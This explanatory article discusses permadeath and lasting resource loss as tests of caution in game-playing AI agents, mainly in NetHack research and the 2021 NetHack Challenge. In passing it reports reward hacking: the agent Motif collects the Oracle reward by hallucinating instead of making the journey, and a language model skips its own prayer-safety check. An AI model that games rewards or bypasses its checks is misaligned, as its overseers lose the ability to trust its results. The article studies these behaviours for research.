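# Permanent death and lasting resource loss in games as tests of cautious play by AI agents

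## What permanent loss asks of a player

Permanent death, or permadeath, is a rule in some video games that ends the run when the player's character dies. The player cannot return to an earlier state of the game and must start again from the beginning to keep playing. Many of these games also have lasting resource loss, which means that supplies, items or opportunities the player uses up or ruins do not come back during that run. The standard example of permadeath is NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987.

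Researchers train and test AI agents on NetHack and on games with milder rules. In Minecraft, the player usually comes back to life. Crafter is a small two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, and in text adventures the player moves through a written story by typing commands. An agent can stay alive for thousands of turns because it is cautious, because it fights well, or because its points happen to lie in safe places. Survival alone therefore doesn't show caution, even in games where mistakes last, which seem a natural test of it. Distinguishing these causes requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

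### How an agent plays for reward

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook sets out the standard model. At each step of play, the agent faces a state (where the character stands, its health, what it carries) and picks an action. The game then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of the game, from its start to death, victory or a limit on steps. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all chance outcomes. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

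In this model, each episode starts afresh however the last one ended, so a character's death has no effect on its successor. The textbook also treats the end of an episode as entry into a state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. Unless a designer adds a penalty, an agent that dies therefore loses only the reward it would have gone on to collect.

Most agents also discount future rewards, multiplying each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% of its full value.

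Discounting can also represent the risk of death. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) weights each future reward by the chance that the agent survives to collect it. If the hazard, the chance of dying in one turn, is constant, the chance of survival falls exponentially with time, just as the weights set by a discount factor do. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ thus plans as if every turn carried a 5% chance of ending the run, in addition to the real dangers of the game. This equivalence holds only if the hazard is known and constant. A player new to a dungeon does not know how dangerous it is, and each turn survived is some evidence that it is less dangerous than feared. For one natural form of that uncertainty, the right weight on a reward $t$ steps away is $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is the average hazard the player expects. At long range,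 this weight falls much more slowly than an exponential discount.

### Four kinds of loss

Under permadeath, a player who dies loses the value of the rest of the run. The size of that loss changes during play. It is large for a strong character with a long game ahead and almost nothing for a character on its last turn.

In some games the character respawns instead, returning to life in the same world, often without its belongings. Death is then a penalty much like any other. The textbook has a close analogue in a robot that earns one point for each empty can it collects. If its battery runs flat, someone has to rescue it, and it loses three points and carries on with a full charge. The penalty is the same however much work the robot has ahead of it.

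Permanent resource loss is harder for an agent to learn about than death. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) mentions scrolls that go blank when the hero enters water, and a medallion that saves its wearer from death once and then crumbles. Neither loss necessarily changes the reward when it happens. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies risks by timing. Most death states are immediate risks because the agent cannot act on the next step, while lasting changes to the environment are delayed risks, whose effects show only later. To learn the value of a scroll, an agent has to connect a death with a scroll it ruined perhaps thousands of turns earlier.

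An unwinnable state is one in which play continues but the goal is out of reach, as when the only key to the last door has burned. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) clearly defines the equivalent in medicine. It calls a patient's state a "dead-end" if a bad outcome is certain whatever doctors do next, even though it has not happened yet. The opposite is a "rescue" state, from which a good outcome can still be reached with certainty if doctors choose the right treatment at each step. A game can leave a player in a dead end for hours without any sign of it. How much this matters depends on the reward. An agent that earns points only for finishing can no longer score, whereas one that earns points for treasure may be hardly worse off.

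A loss is permanent only if nobody can return the game to an earlier saved state, which undoes death and every other loss since that save. Permanence therefore depends partly on the people running the experiment. Küttler and colleagues forbid saving and reloading when researchers test an agent on NetHack, but don't restrict it in training.

### Disliking risk and having something to lose

Suppose an agent can take a sure 50 points, or a gamble with an even chance of 120 points or nothing. The gamble averages 60 points, so an agent that maximises its average result takes it. An agent that takes the sure 50 is risk-averse, because it accepts a lower average in exchange for a less variable result. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a similar example of a bettor who prefers a certain payoff of 3 to a bet that averages 4.5 but loses half the time.

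Designers can build this attitude into an agent. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) works with an objective that replaces the plain average of the return $G$ by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left(e^{\beta G}\right) \approx \text{average of } G + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{variance of } G .$$

The approximation holds for small $\beta$. A negative $\beta$ lowers the value of variable results, and a positive one raises it. At $\beta = -0.01$ the gamble above is worth about 43 points, so the agent takes the sure 50. At $\beta = -0.001$ it is worth about 58, so the agent gambles. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the formula becomes the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, which does not depend on variance, so ordinary training gives an agent no built-in aversion to risk.

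An agent that cares only about its average score can still play very carefully. If losing the gamble also kills the character, and the rest of the run is worth 100 points to a character that lives, the sure option brings 50 + 100 = 150 points. The gamble brings 220 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 110. The same agent that gambled before now takes the 50, and it would do so whenever the rest of the run was worth more than 20 points. This is instrumental caution, which means avoiding danger because death would cut off future reward, without disliking risk itself.

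Instrumental caution arises under many ways of awarding points. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) examines the best play in Pac-Man when other reward functions replace the game's own score. For most of them, an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited run avoids dying immediately, because a living Pac-Man can still reach many more outcomes than a dead one. The result does not cover every reward function, and it depends on the agent looking indefinitely far ahead.

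In a small grid world from *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), an observer would learn little about an agent's caution from seeing it take the safe path. The low-risk routes return about 2.99. The riskiest route returns about 4.5 one time in eight, but averages only three quarters of what the low-risk routes do. A risk-neutral agent therefore does best on a low-risk route, and only a risk-seeking agent would prefer the riskiest one.

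### A safe level and a deep level

An agent's choice can reverse depending on how far ahead it looks. In a dungeon with two levels, for example, the character collects points each turn and then risks death. The safe level gives 2 points a turn with a 1% chance of death, and the deep level gives 5 points a turn with a 5% chance.

Suppose a level gives a character $r$ points per turn, and the character dies with probability $p$ each turn. With no limit on turns, the character collects $r$ on the first turn, an average of $r(1-p)$ on the second, $r(1-p)^2$ on the third, and so on, for an average total of $r/p$. That is 2/0.01 = 200 points on the safe level and 5/0.05 = 100 on the deep one, so an agent that only maximises its average score stays on the safe level.

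If only $N$ turns remain, the series stops early and the total is $r(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. With 20 turns left, the total is about 36 points on the safe level and 64 on the deep one, so the agent goes deep. A discount factor has a similar effect even when the game has no turn limit, because each successive term is multiplied by $\gamma$ as well as by the chance of surviving. The total becomes $r/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the agent again chooses the deep level, where the total is about 51 points, compared with 34 on the safe level.

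| What lies ahead | Safe level | Deep level | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no discounting | 200 | 100 | Safe |
| 20 turns left, no discounting | 36 | 64 | Deep |
| No limit, discount factor 0.95 | 34 | 51 | Deep |
| No limit, discount factor 0.99 | 101 | 84 | Safe |

The dungeon and the agent's attitude to risk are the same in every row, but an observer would call its play prudent in two rows and reckless in the other two. In the discounted cases, the switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.984. An engineer may well choose the discount factor for reasons unrelated to caution, such as keeping the training stable.

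The deep level yields 3 more points a turn than the safe level and raises the chance of death each turn by 4 percentage points, so without discounting, going down is worthwhile whenever a death loses the agent less than 3/0.04 = 75 points. This threshold accounts for all the results in the table. Under permadeath, a death loses the value of the remaining run, so an agent that knows how many turns are left and can change levels freely should stay on the safe level until 28 turns remain and then go down. Under a respawn rule with a fixed penalty of 3 points, like the robot's rescue, the safe level nets 1.97 points a turn and the deep level 4.85, so the agent should go down however long the game lasts.

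The example also shows why staying safe is poor evidence of risk aversion. With no limit on turns, the total varies more on the safe level than on the deep level, with a standard deviation of about 199 points against 97, because some characters on the safe level live for a very long time. The careful agent is accepting more variance for a higher average. An agent that stayed on the safe level with 20 turns left would be giving up 28 points on average for a steadier result. That would look like risk aversion, unless the agent had misjudged the odds or could not see how many turns were left.

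Trained agents can learn to adjust their risk-taking to the time left if they can observe it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small task in which a car waits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns its only reward by getting there. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. With unlimited time, the car is sure to reach the exit by staying in the queue. With only nine turns left, it must move forward on every turn, which happens about 0.2% of the time if it stays in the queue and about 13% of the time if it overtakes. An agent that received the remaining time as input learned to vary its risks with the time and distance left. Agents without that input could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for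 each position, and that mixture depended on the random starting point of the training.

The same researchers found that agents with the same body could behave differently depending on how training treated the time limit. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward and fall at the last moment, which gained a little distance. When training instead credited the agent at the time limit with the estimated value of continuing, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200.

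The horizon has a stronger effect on an agent when its resources are low. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose rewards go into a budget and whose task stops when the budget reaches zero. In their example, an assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one answer to give. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, an average of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, an average of 4.5. But the agent can only lose the 10 points it holds, so its own average is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, and it gives the extreme answer. An agent whose game character is close to death is in much the same position.

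Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a low budget pushes such an agent towards survival when the horizon is long and towards risk when it is short, while a large enough budget lets it maximise the plain average. They call the survival-seeking behaviour risk-averse, but note that this is not the usual sense of the term; here it counts as instrumental caution. Their theorems assume that the agent knows all the odds and plans perfectly, so an agent that has to learn the odds by dying may behave differently.

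The reward that trains an agent and the score that researchers report for it can penalize death differently. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) gives Crafter agents a small penalty for each point of health lost and none for death itself, and its score counts an achievement as unlocked even if the character dies a moment later. Some scores for other games record the furthest point a run reached, so a later death does not lower them. An agent that looks reckless may be playing correctly under such a rule. Judging an agent's caution from its results therefore requires knowing how much a death reduced its training reward and how much it reduces its reported score.

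## NetHack's lasting dangers and what trained agents learned to avoid

A NetHack player guides a hero down through more than 50 dungeon levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, then escapes with it through five extremely hard final levels. NetHack Wiki's *Ascension* explains that the player wins by offering the Amulet on the high altar of the hero's own god, and the hero then becomes a demigod. The game builds new levels for every run, so a player who dies cannot memorise a safe route for the next attempt.

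Winning is rare even among people who play on public servers. NetHack Scoreboard's *Variant Popularity In 2024* lists 127,696 games of standard NetHack for that year and 1,946 wins, or about 1.5% of games. Only 429 of the 3,331 players won a game. The average game lasted about 4,600 turns. According to Küttler and colleagues, a win takes an expert tens of thousands of turns and can easily take other players hundreds of thousands. To have an even chance of surviving 30,000 turns, a player must keep the average risk of death below about 1 in 43,000 per turn. Some people do much better. By October 2020, one public server had recorded a streak of 61 wins, so most dangers in the game must be avoidable for someone who knows them.

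### Mistakes that last

A NetHack run ends when the hero's hit points, the measure of health, reach zero. It also ends if the hero climbs the staircase up from the first level, which leads out of the dungeon. An agent that starts training by trying actions at random can therefore end its run without meeting a monster. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a project on memory for language models, warns of both endings in its instructions to the models that play NetHack.

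Hunger is a slower danger. A hero who does not eat becomes Hungry, then Weak, then starts Fainting, and finally starves. Monster corpses provide food, but they rot, and eating a rotten one can kill the hero. A hero who eats too much at once may choke to death.

Prayer can rescue a character, but only one who is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently. After praying, a character must wait a long time before praying safely again, and praying at the wrong time can be fatal. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a character with 3 of its 18 hit points left died while praying, after the language model controlling it bypassed its own check on whether prayer was safe.

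Other supplies don't come back, and a player may need them long after finding them. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa's island, which the hero must pass late in the game. The surrounding water rusts metal weapons and armour, and a kraken in it can drown the hero. A can of grease protects against both. Medusa's gaze kills instantly unless the hero covers their eyes with a towel or reflects it with a mirror. A hero who used up the grease on an earlier level has to cross without it or find another way, such as freezing the water with magic.

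Experienced players still die of simple, avoidable errors so often that they have an acronym for it, YASD ("Yet Another Stupid Death").

### Seven tasks, none of which pays for survival

Küttler and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment in 2020, which connects a learning program to the game without changing the rules. They defined seven tasks and trained agents on each for a billion steps, using four kinds of hero. The table gives results for two of these heroes, the monk and the valkyrie.

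| Task | What earns reward | Average turns per run (monk, valkyrie) | Average dungeon level reached (monk, valkyrie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 100 for reaching the stairs down | 252, 329 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Pet | 100 for reaching the stairs with the hero's pet alongside | 297, 379 | 1.1, 1.0 |
| Eat | Each gain in nutrition | 1,254, 1,713 | 1.2, 1.1 |
| Gold | Each piece of gold collected | 947, 1,032 | 4.2, 3.5 |
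| Scout | 1 for each newly uncovered map square | 838, 852 | 5.3, 5.1 |
| Score | Each gain in the in-game score | 932, 908 | 5.4, 4.8 |
| Oracle | 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives between levels 5 and 9 | 876, 1,323 | 1.1, 1.1 |

None of these seven tasks rewards an agent for staying alive or penalizes it for dying. The only penalty they all share is 0.001 for an action that does not advance the game's clock, such as walking into a wall. Any caution an agent learns on these tasks should therefore be instrumental.

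The valkyrie lived almost twice as long when training rewarded eating as when it rewarded score. The researchers trained both agents in the same way except for the reward, though an observer might call the one rewarded for eating careful because it stayed near the surface and kept itself fed. An agent can also live long without succeeding at its task. The valkyrie on the Oracle task almost never found the Oracle and barely left the first level, but it still outlived the one trained for score. The wizard showed the same pattern, though the monk and the tourist did not.

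The rewards also explain some dangerous habits. On the staircase task, agents learned to kick in locked doors, although kicking reduces health and a misplaced kick against a wall can kill. They received 100 points for reaching the stairs and nothing afterwards, so they had little reason to arrive in good health. On the eating task, a monk or tourist can collect points immediately by eating all its food, but this risks choking and leaves none for later. The tourist survived only 423 turns on average.

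During training, Küttler and colleagues replaced each reward $r$ with $\tanh(r/100)$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. A sure 100 points becomes 0.76, while an even chance of 200 points or nothing averages 0.48, although both average 100 points in the game. This makes the agent mildly averse to risk in the points it earns on a single step, but it adds no penalty for dying.

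They also report that some of the agents discounted the game's rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. A reward 1,000 steps away then keeps 37% of its value, but one 30,000 steps away keeps less than a trillionth. Ascending doubles the in-game score of a hero who has stayed loyal to the same god, but that bonus is much too far away to affect early play. These agents therefore had some reason to stay alive for the next thousand steps, but almost none to plan for a winning run.

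Küttler and colleagues write that NetHack "is designed to heavily punish careless exploration policies". They argue that this makes it ideal for research on curiosity-driven learning and on safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep agents out of harmful situations as they learn and act. NetHack clearly does punish carelessness, but an agent can learn from the punishment only if it affects the reward, and on these tasks the only effect is the loss of future points. Agents also died often in training, and Küttler and colleagues report 863,918,816 simulated deaths in their acknowledgements.

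"The NetHack Learning Environment" sets a strict test of survival as its standard for solving the game: an agent must win ten games in a row, with randomly chosen heroes in dungeons it has never seen. The paper considers this out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommends that researchers compare in-game scores in the meantime, though it warns that experts can win with deliberately low ones. The score gives credit for depth, kills and gold even when the hero dies soon afterwards.

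In their own experiment with curiosity, they gave agents in some runs a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus was non-episodic, meaning that the agent's estimate of future bonuses carried on past the hero's death into the next run. On the score task, the bonus raised the average score of all four heroes, but all four also died sooner. The tourist changed most, going from 11 points in 795 turns to 219 points in 490 turns. On the gold and scout tasks, however, several heroes lived longer with the bonus. Counting future bonuses past death can't fully explain these results, because the bonus also changed where the agents went and how much they learned.

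### What killed the agents

The 2020 agents could only move, search, kick and eat. They could not pray, read scrolls or drink potions, so a badly wounded hero had few ways to survive. Their deaths show what killed heroes that lacked most of the game's remedies.

Küttler and colleagues tracked the share of runs that ended in each kind of death. As training went on, starvation and traps ended a smaller share of runs, while gnome lords, gnome kings, chameleons and even mind flayers killed more heroes. The researchers think that agents that have begun to fight and go deeper are likely to die in combat before they can starve or fall into a deadly trap.

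This could happen even if the agents got no better at dealing with hunger. Suppose that a hero who never eats starves on turn 1,500, and that until then monsters kill it with the same probability each turn. About 47% of heroes live long enough to starve if that probability is 0.05%, but only about 5% do if it rises to 0.2%. Starvation becomes a rare cause of death even though no hero has learned to eat, and the average life falls from about 1,060 turns to 475.

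The best runs on the score task support the researchers' explanation. The researchers list the cause of death in the top five runs for each hero, giving 20 runs without the curiosity bonus and 20 with it. Without the bonus, monsters killed 19 of the 20 heroes, and the other died from kicking a wall. With the bonus, four starved, including a valkyrie on level 10, and another died from eating a rotten dwarf corpse. Combat seems to have hidden the hunger problem in the overall figures, although 20 runs selected for high scores are a small and unusual sample.

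A stronger test would compare the chance of starving per turn, early and late in training, among heroes who had survived the same number of turns. The published curves show the share of runs that ended from each cause, which also depends on how often the other causes ended runs. Traps ended less than 3% of runs on every task, so there was little to explain for them.

The agents' record with rotten food is harder to interpret. On the score and scout tasks, they quickly learned to avoid eating rotten corpses. The reward had no term for food, so this may be a case of instrumental caution, and an easy one to learn if death follows soon after the meal. But deaths from rotten food would have fallen just as much if the agents had simply eaten less.

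Food poisoning then became a prominent cause of death again towards the end of training. An increase in combat deaths can't explain this, since it should have lowered the shares of both food poisoning and starvation. Agents that fought better and lived longer may have left more corpses and had more chances to eat them. They may also have become worse at avoiding unsafe food. Or food poisoning's share of deaths may have risen only because other dangers shrank. Küttler and colleagues do not offer a cause, and their curves can't distinguish between these possibilities.

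The agents on the scout task came closest to what a person would call prudent play. They went about as deep as the agents that played for score but gained less experience, which in NetHack comes largely from killing monsters. Küttler and colleagues suggest that avoiding fights lowered the chance of an early death and also kept the heroes' experience level low, so that the game generated weaker monsters. Human players sometimes use the same tactic. However, the scout task gave a point for each new map square and nothing for fighting, so an agent had no reason to pick fights even if it placed no value on survival. All four heroes lived longer on the scout task than on the score task when the agents had the curiosity bonus, but only the wizard did without it.

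### Agents trained since 2020

Later researchers often started from recorded games, so that the agent did not have to discover everything by dying. Küttler and colleagues had pointed to a public collection of over five million human games. Players on public servers rarely win, so an agent that copied all those players equally would mostly copy people who went on to lose.

The leading neural agents up to 2024 learned from AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *diff History for Neural Language Agents*, recorded AutoAscend's play in 10,000 dungeons and cut the games into 500,000 fragments of up to 64 steps. They then trained a language model to predict the next action from recent changes on the screen. The model matched the best neural agents of the time with 1,800 times fewer training examples. AutoAscend and similar programs still played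 far better than any of these neural agents.

This model received no reward in training, so its training included no measure of how bad a death is. If it retreats when wounded, it does so because AutoAscend did. A training fragment of 64 steps will seldom contain both a wasted supply and the death it eventually causes. The model can therefore learn to save supplies only by imitating a program that already saves them.

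*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes a 2024 agent called Motif. Its developers asked a language model what looked like progress in NetHack and used the answers, instead of the game's points, to build a reward. Motif succeeded at the Oracle task 40% of the time, while earlier methods had mostly failed. The developers had expected success to require long-term survival, because the Oracle lives several levels down.

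Motif got around that by making its hero hallucinate, which makes creatures look like other creatures. The environment only checked whether something that looked like the Oracle stood next to the hero, so Motif could collect the reward without the journey that was supposed to make survival necessary. The task rewarded reaching the Oracle but not surviving. Motif's success rate is therefore no evidence of prudence, and little evidence of the skills the task was meant to test.

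An agent's controls can affect its survival as much as its rewards do. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) trains agents on the NetHack score task, which rewards gaining points but not staying alive. An agent on this task can choose to eat, but it must then press the key for a particular item, and that key is often missing from its allowed actions. The researchers changed the controls so that the program picks an available item at random whenever the agent chooses to eat. Without this change, they explain, the agent soon starves, which limits both the length of the run and its progress. Some starvation on the score task may therefore reflect a missing key rather than carelessness about food. If agents live longer after such a change, that part of the improvement comes from the researchers' change rather than from anything the agents learned.

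Many projects first train an agent to imitate recorded play, then fine-tune it (train it further) on reward through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can erase some of what the agent copied. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this problem by Wołczyk and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models Is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. An agent that starts every run on the first level and usually dies near it gets little practice on deeper levels. Each update changes the same network, so improvements in early play can overwrite what the agent had learned about later dangers. Responses to rare emergencies can be overwritten too, since an agent may go through thousands of updates without needing them.

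Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3.5-4B, to play a human valkyrie. The reward was the change in the in-game score, again with no reward for surviving. Some agents chose only basic commands, such as single moves and kicks. Others chose from 78 ready-made skills, short programs for tasks such as exploring, fighting, praying, escaping, or resting until fully healed. A skill also stops and returns control to the model when the hero loses health or a new enemy comes within reach. Any caution the skill-using agents showed therefore came partly from the programmers.

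| Qwen-3.5-4B | Average in-game score | Average deepest level |
|---|---|---|
| Basic commands, before training | 36 | 1.2 |
| Basic commands, after reinforcement learning | 335 | 1.5 |
| Skills, before training | 216 | 2.5 |
| Skills, after reinforcement learning | 675 | 5.5 |
| Skills, after imitation only | 626 | 4.7 |
| Skills, after imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,016 | 5.9 |

With basic commands, training raised the agent's score ninefold but hardly took it any deeper. The agent with skills played for the same points and went down to level 5 or 6. The first agent probably stayed shallow because finding and reaching the stairs one keypress at a time was too hard for it, as it had been before training. An observer who knew only how deep the two trained agents went might mistake this for prudence.

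For the last two rows, Cupiał and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 1,024 games played by a larger language model. Reinforcement learning then improved the average results, so the agent's gains outweighed anything it forgot. But they judged play by the score, the deepest level reached and a progression score based on the highest dungeon and experience levels reached. None of these falls when the hero dies. An agent could stop resting when wounded, die sooner and still improve on all three, as long as it earned points faster.

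Cupiał and colleagues mention long-term resource management among the problems that go beyond their skills. Their runs also stopped after 5,000 steps. Saving a can of grease for Medusa's island is unlikely to help an agent in a run that short, even if the agent has learned what the grease is for.

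## The 2021 NetHack Challenge and agents that stayed near the surface

In 2021, a group that included several creators of the NetHack Learning Environment invited the public to build a program that could win the game. Entrants could train a neural network, write rules by hand or combine the two. Over 144 days, 483 entrants registered and sent in 631 submissions, according to *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). Programs could use all 113 keyboard actions, up from 23 in the 2020 experiments, so their heroes could now pray, drink potions and read scrolls. The hero's role also changed from game to game, so a program had to play weak roles such as tourist and healer as well as strong ones such as valkyrie.

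The organisers ranked programs by number of wins, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. Each submission played 512 games during development. Teams that reached the final phase could enter three submissions, each of which played up to 4,096 games. According to the NetHack Challenge results page, no program won any of the more than half a million evaluation games, so the median decided the ranking.

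AutoAscend, a hand-written program that researchers later used to teach neural agents, came first with a median of about 5,300 points. That was nearly three times the median of RAPH, the best entry that used a neural network. Hand-written programs took the top three places. A winning run needs at least 12,200 points, and winning runs by people average about 7 million. AutoAscend did much better than its overall median with strong heroes, and about one in 20 of its valkyries passed 30,000 points.

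### AutoAscend's safety rules

AutoAscend's developers programmed all of its cautious behavior themselves rather than training it on a reward, and they describe that behavior in enough detail to follow step by step.

The program, published as *AutoAscend*, normally explores. When it detects a monster, a combat routine interrupts the exploring, and when the hero is in serious danger, an emergency healing routine interrupts the combat. Healing can mean a potion, a spell or a prayer.

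AutoAscend's combat routine chooses among 34 options. The hero can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or engrave the word "Elbereth" on the floor. NetHackWiki's *Standard strategy* explains that most monsters flee from this word while it is intact, although it soon wears away if written in dust. The routine gives each option a priority and takes the one with the highest. It calculates damage with formulas from NetHack's own code, and it does not strike some creatures, such as the floating eye, at close range.

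For food, the program follows a fixed order:

1. Eat fresh corpses that are safe to eat, until the hero is full.
2. If there are none, and the hero is at least Hungry, eat rations from the pack.
3. As a last resort, pray when the hero is Fainting, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

This order makes sense for a player whose losses are permanent, because the hero eats corpses before they rot and saves the rations, which keep. The first two rules also seem to have worked. Hambro and colleagues analysed up to 12,288 games for each finalist, and none of AutoAscend's heroes choked to death. Food poisoning killed 60 of them, or about 0.5%, while rotten food killed about 6% of the heroes in the third-placed neural entry.

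The prayer rule is riskier. NetHackWiki advises players to leave 1,000 turns between prayers, twice AutoAscend's minimum, and to pray as soon as hunger makes the hero Weak, without waiting for the Fainting stage. An angry god killed 204 of AutoAscend's heroes, fewer than 2%. The risk may be reasonable, since a prayer that fails three times in ten is still a good choice for a hero who will otherwise almost certainly die. Waiting until the hero faints probably allows more turns between prayers, but a hero who has fainted can't fight back.

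Rules like these are not enough to keep a hero alive for long. In *Playing NetHack with LLMs*, Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAscend and a much simpler hand-written program for 100 games each with a valkyrie. The simple program also fought nearby monsters, tried to heal when health fell below 60%, and ate when hungry. It averaged about 1,300 turns and 250 points, compared with about 21,200 turns and 11,300 points for AutoAscend. Some of the gap must come from AutoAscend's greater skill, including better fighting and detailed knowledge of monsters and food. But AutoAscend also stayed on the first level until its hero reached experience level 8, while the simple program took the stairs down as soon as it had nothing left to explore. The comparison can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of staying on the first level.

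### What RAPH did when a monster was near

RAPH used hand-written rules for exploring, eating and managing its pack, and switched to a neural network only when a monster came close. The team trained this network only on stretches of play with a hostile monster in view, so any caution it learned was about fighting. The network did not control how much food the hero carried or when to go downstairs.

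| What the trained network did | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Move or attack at close range | 66% |
| Attack from a distance | 21.6% |
| Wait | 11% |
| Engrave "Elbereth" | 0.3% |
| Pray | 0.1% |

The two most obviously protective actions make up 0.4% of the total, but that low share doesn't show that the agent neglected safety. It prayed on 0.1% of its steps, or once in every 1,000, and players who follow NetHackWiki's advice pray no more often than once in 1,000 turns. An agent that prayed on 5% of its steps would anger its god and die. A better measure of caution would be how often the network prayed when the hero was badly hurt and prayer was safe.

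The larger shares are just as hard to interpret. The category "move or attack at close range" includes both running away and charging. Waiting can let a wounded hero recover, but it can also let the hero strike first by making an approaching monster use up its turn. Rare actions can also matter a great deal, since an angry god killed 144 of RAPH's heroes, or roughly 1.2%.

The best purely neural entry came from a team at Kakao Brain, a Korean AI company. They trained separate networks for five of the weaker roles, each with its own extra reward. For example, rangers earned more for killing monsters with arrows, and wizards for killing them with spells. To encourage healing, the team rewarded healers according to the change in their hit points.

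That may look like a direct reward for staying alive, but the sums work out differently. If losses count as well as gains, and $h_t$ is the hero's hit points at step $t$, the rewards over a run of $n$ steps add up to

$$(h_1-h_0)+(h_2-h_1)+\dots+(h_n-h_{n-1}) = h_n-h_0 .$$

A hero who dies ends with $h_n = 0$, so the extra reward over every fatal run totals $-h_0$, whether the run lasted 100 turns or 10,000. Without discounting, this reward gives a healer that will eventually die no reason to postpone death. With discounting, a later loss counts for less, so delaying death has some benefit. A healer's main reason to live longer is still the other points it could collect.

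### Why entrants kept weak heroes upstairs

Several teams kept their heroes near the surface on purpose. Hambro and colleagues see signs that RAPH and the third-placed neural entry restricted their heroes to the first level, though heroes could still leave it by accident if they fell through a hole or teleported. They say that staying there protects weak characters from dangerous monsters, and they attribute the strategy to the ranking, which gave teams a strong incentive to improve their below-average heroes.

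The incentive came from the use of the median. If a program's median score is 5,000, raising a valkyrie's score from 30,000 to 60,000 leaves the median unchanged because that game was already in the upper half, but raising a tourist's score from 1,000 to 6,000 moves a game into the upper half and raises the median. Because the rotation included many weak roles, the games near the median were played by heroes who could not survive for long on the deeper levels.

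Suppose a program can earn 4,000 points in every game by killing weak monsters on the first level. If it goes deep instead, it earns 50,000 points in one game out of five and 1,500 in the rest, for an average of 11,200 and a median of 1,500. If teams are ranked by median score, a team will rank higher by keeping its program on the first level, even though this lowers its average by 7,200 points.

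Measured in in-game points, that is risk aversion, but the team might not dislike risk. It wants the best rank, and the organisers' formula rewards steady results. The formula can also reward recklessness. If a tourist can't reach the median by staying on the upper levels, the team loses nothing by sending it on a risky descent, because a game that ends at 500 points counts the same as one that ends at 4,000 when both are below the median.

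*AI Finds A Way* treats camping on the early levels as reward hacking, an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It describes many high-scoring agents as having "learned" to camp, which overstates the role of training in the leading entries. AutoAscend had a written rule to stay on the first level, and hand-written rules also decided when RAPH's network had control. The organisers write on the NetHack Challenge page that many entrants "elected to 'camp'". In these cases, people worked out what the scoring rule rewarded and programmed their agents to do it, so the camping offers little evidence of what an agent learns from the threat of permanent death.

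### Quitting while ahead

Some programs went further and quit their own games once their score passed a certain threshold. Hambro and colleagues found the clearest signs of this in RAPH and the second-placed hand-written entry, and they explain it as a way to avoid using up the available time.

During development, a submission had two hours to play 512 games, or about 14 seconds a game. In the forum thread *Are the specs for the machine that the evaluations are run on available anywhere?*, Maciej Sypetkowski, who co-wrote AutoAscend, calculated that this allowed an average of 21,000 to 28,000 steps per game. He estimated that a win would take about 400,000. A program attempting wins would therefore have to abandon at least 93% of its games early. AutoAscend already averaged more than 40,000 steps a game, and he wrote that his team had resorted to tricks such as quitting once a game had passed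 the median. He asked for at least ten times as much time. In the final phase, each submission had about a day for 4,096 games, or about 21 seconds a game, one and a half times the earlier allowance.

Quitting this way does not lower the program's ranking. Suppose five games would score 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 60,000 points if the program played them out. If it instead quits whenever it reaches 6,000, the last two games end at 6,000. The mean drops from 15,400 to 4,000, but the median stays at 5,000. The program can spend the time it saves on heroes who are still below 6,000.

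Quitting is as final for the hero as death. It gives up all further points and levels, and in this contest it also gave up whatever small chance there was of a win. Yet the programs that kept their weak heroes on the upper levels for safety also quit as soon as the score was high enough. This is hard to reconcile with any value placed on survival itself, but it fits the ranking, because a hero above the median had nothing more to gain. The useful horizon had ended, as it does near the end of the example with the safe and deep levels, although the game would have allowed thousands more turns.

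### Hunger on the upper levels

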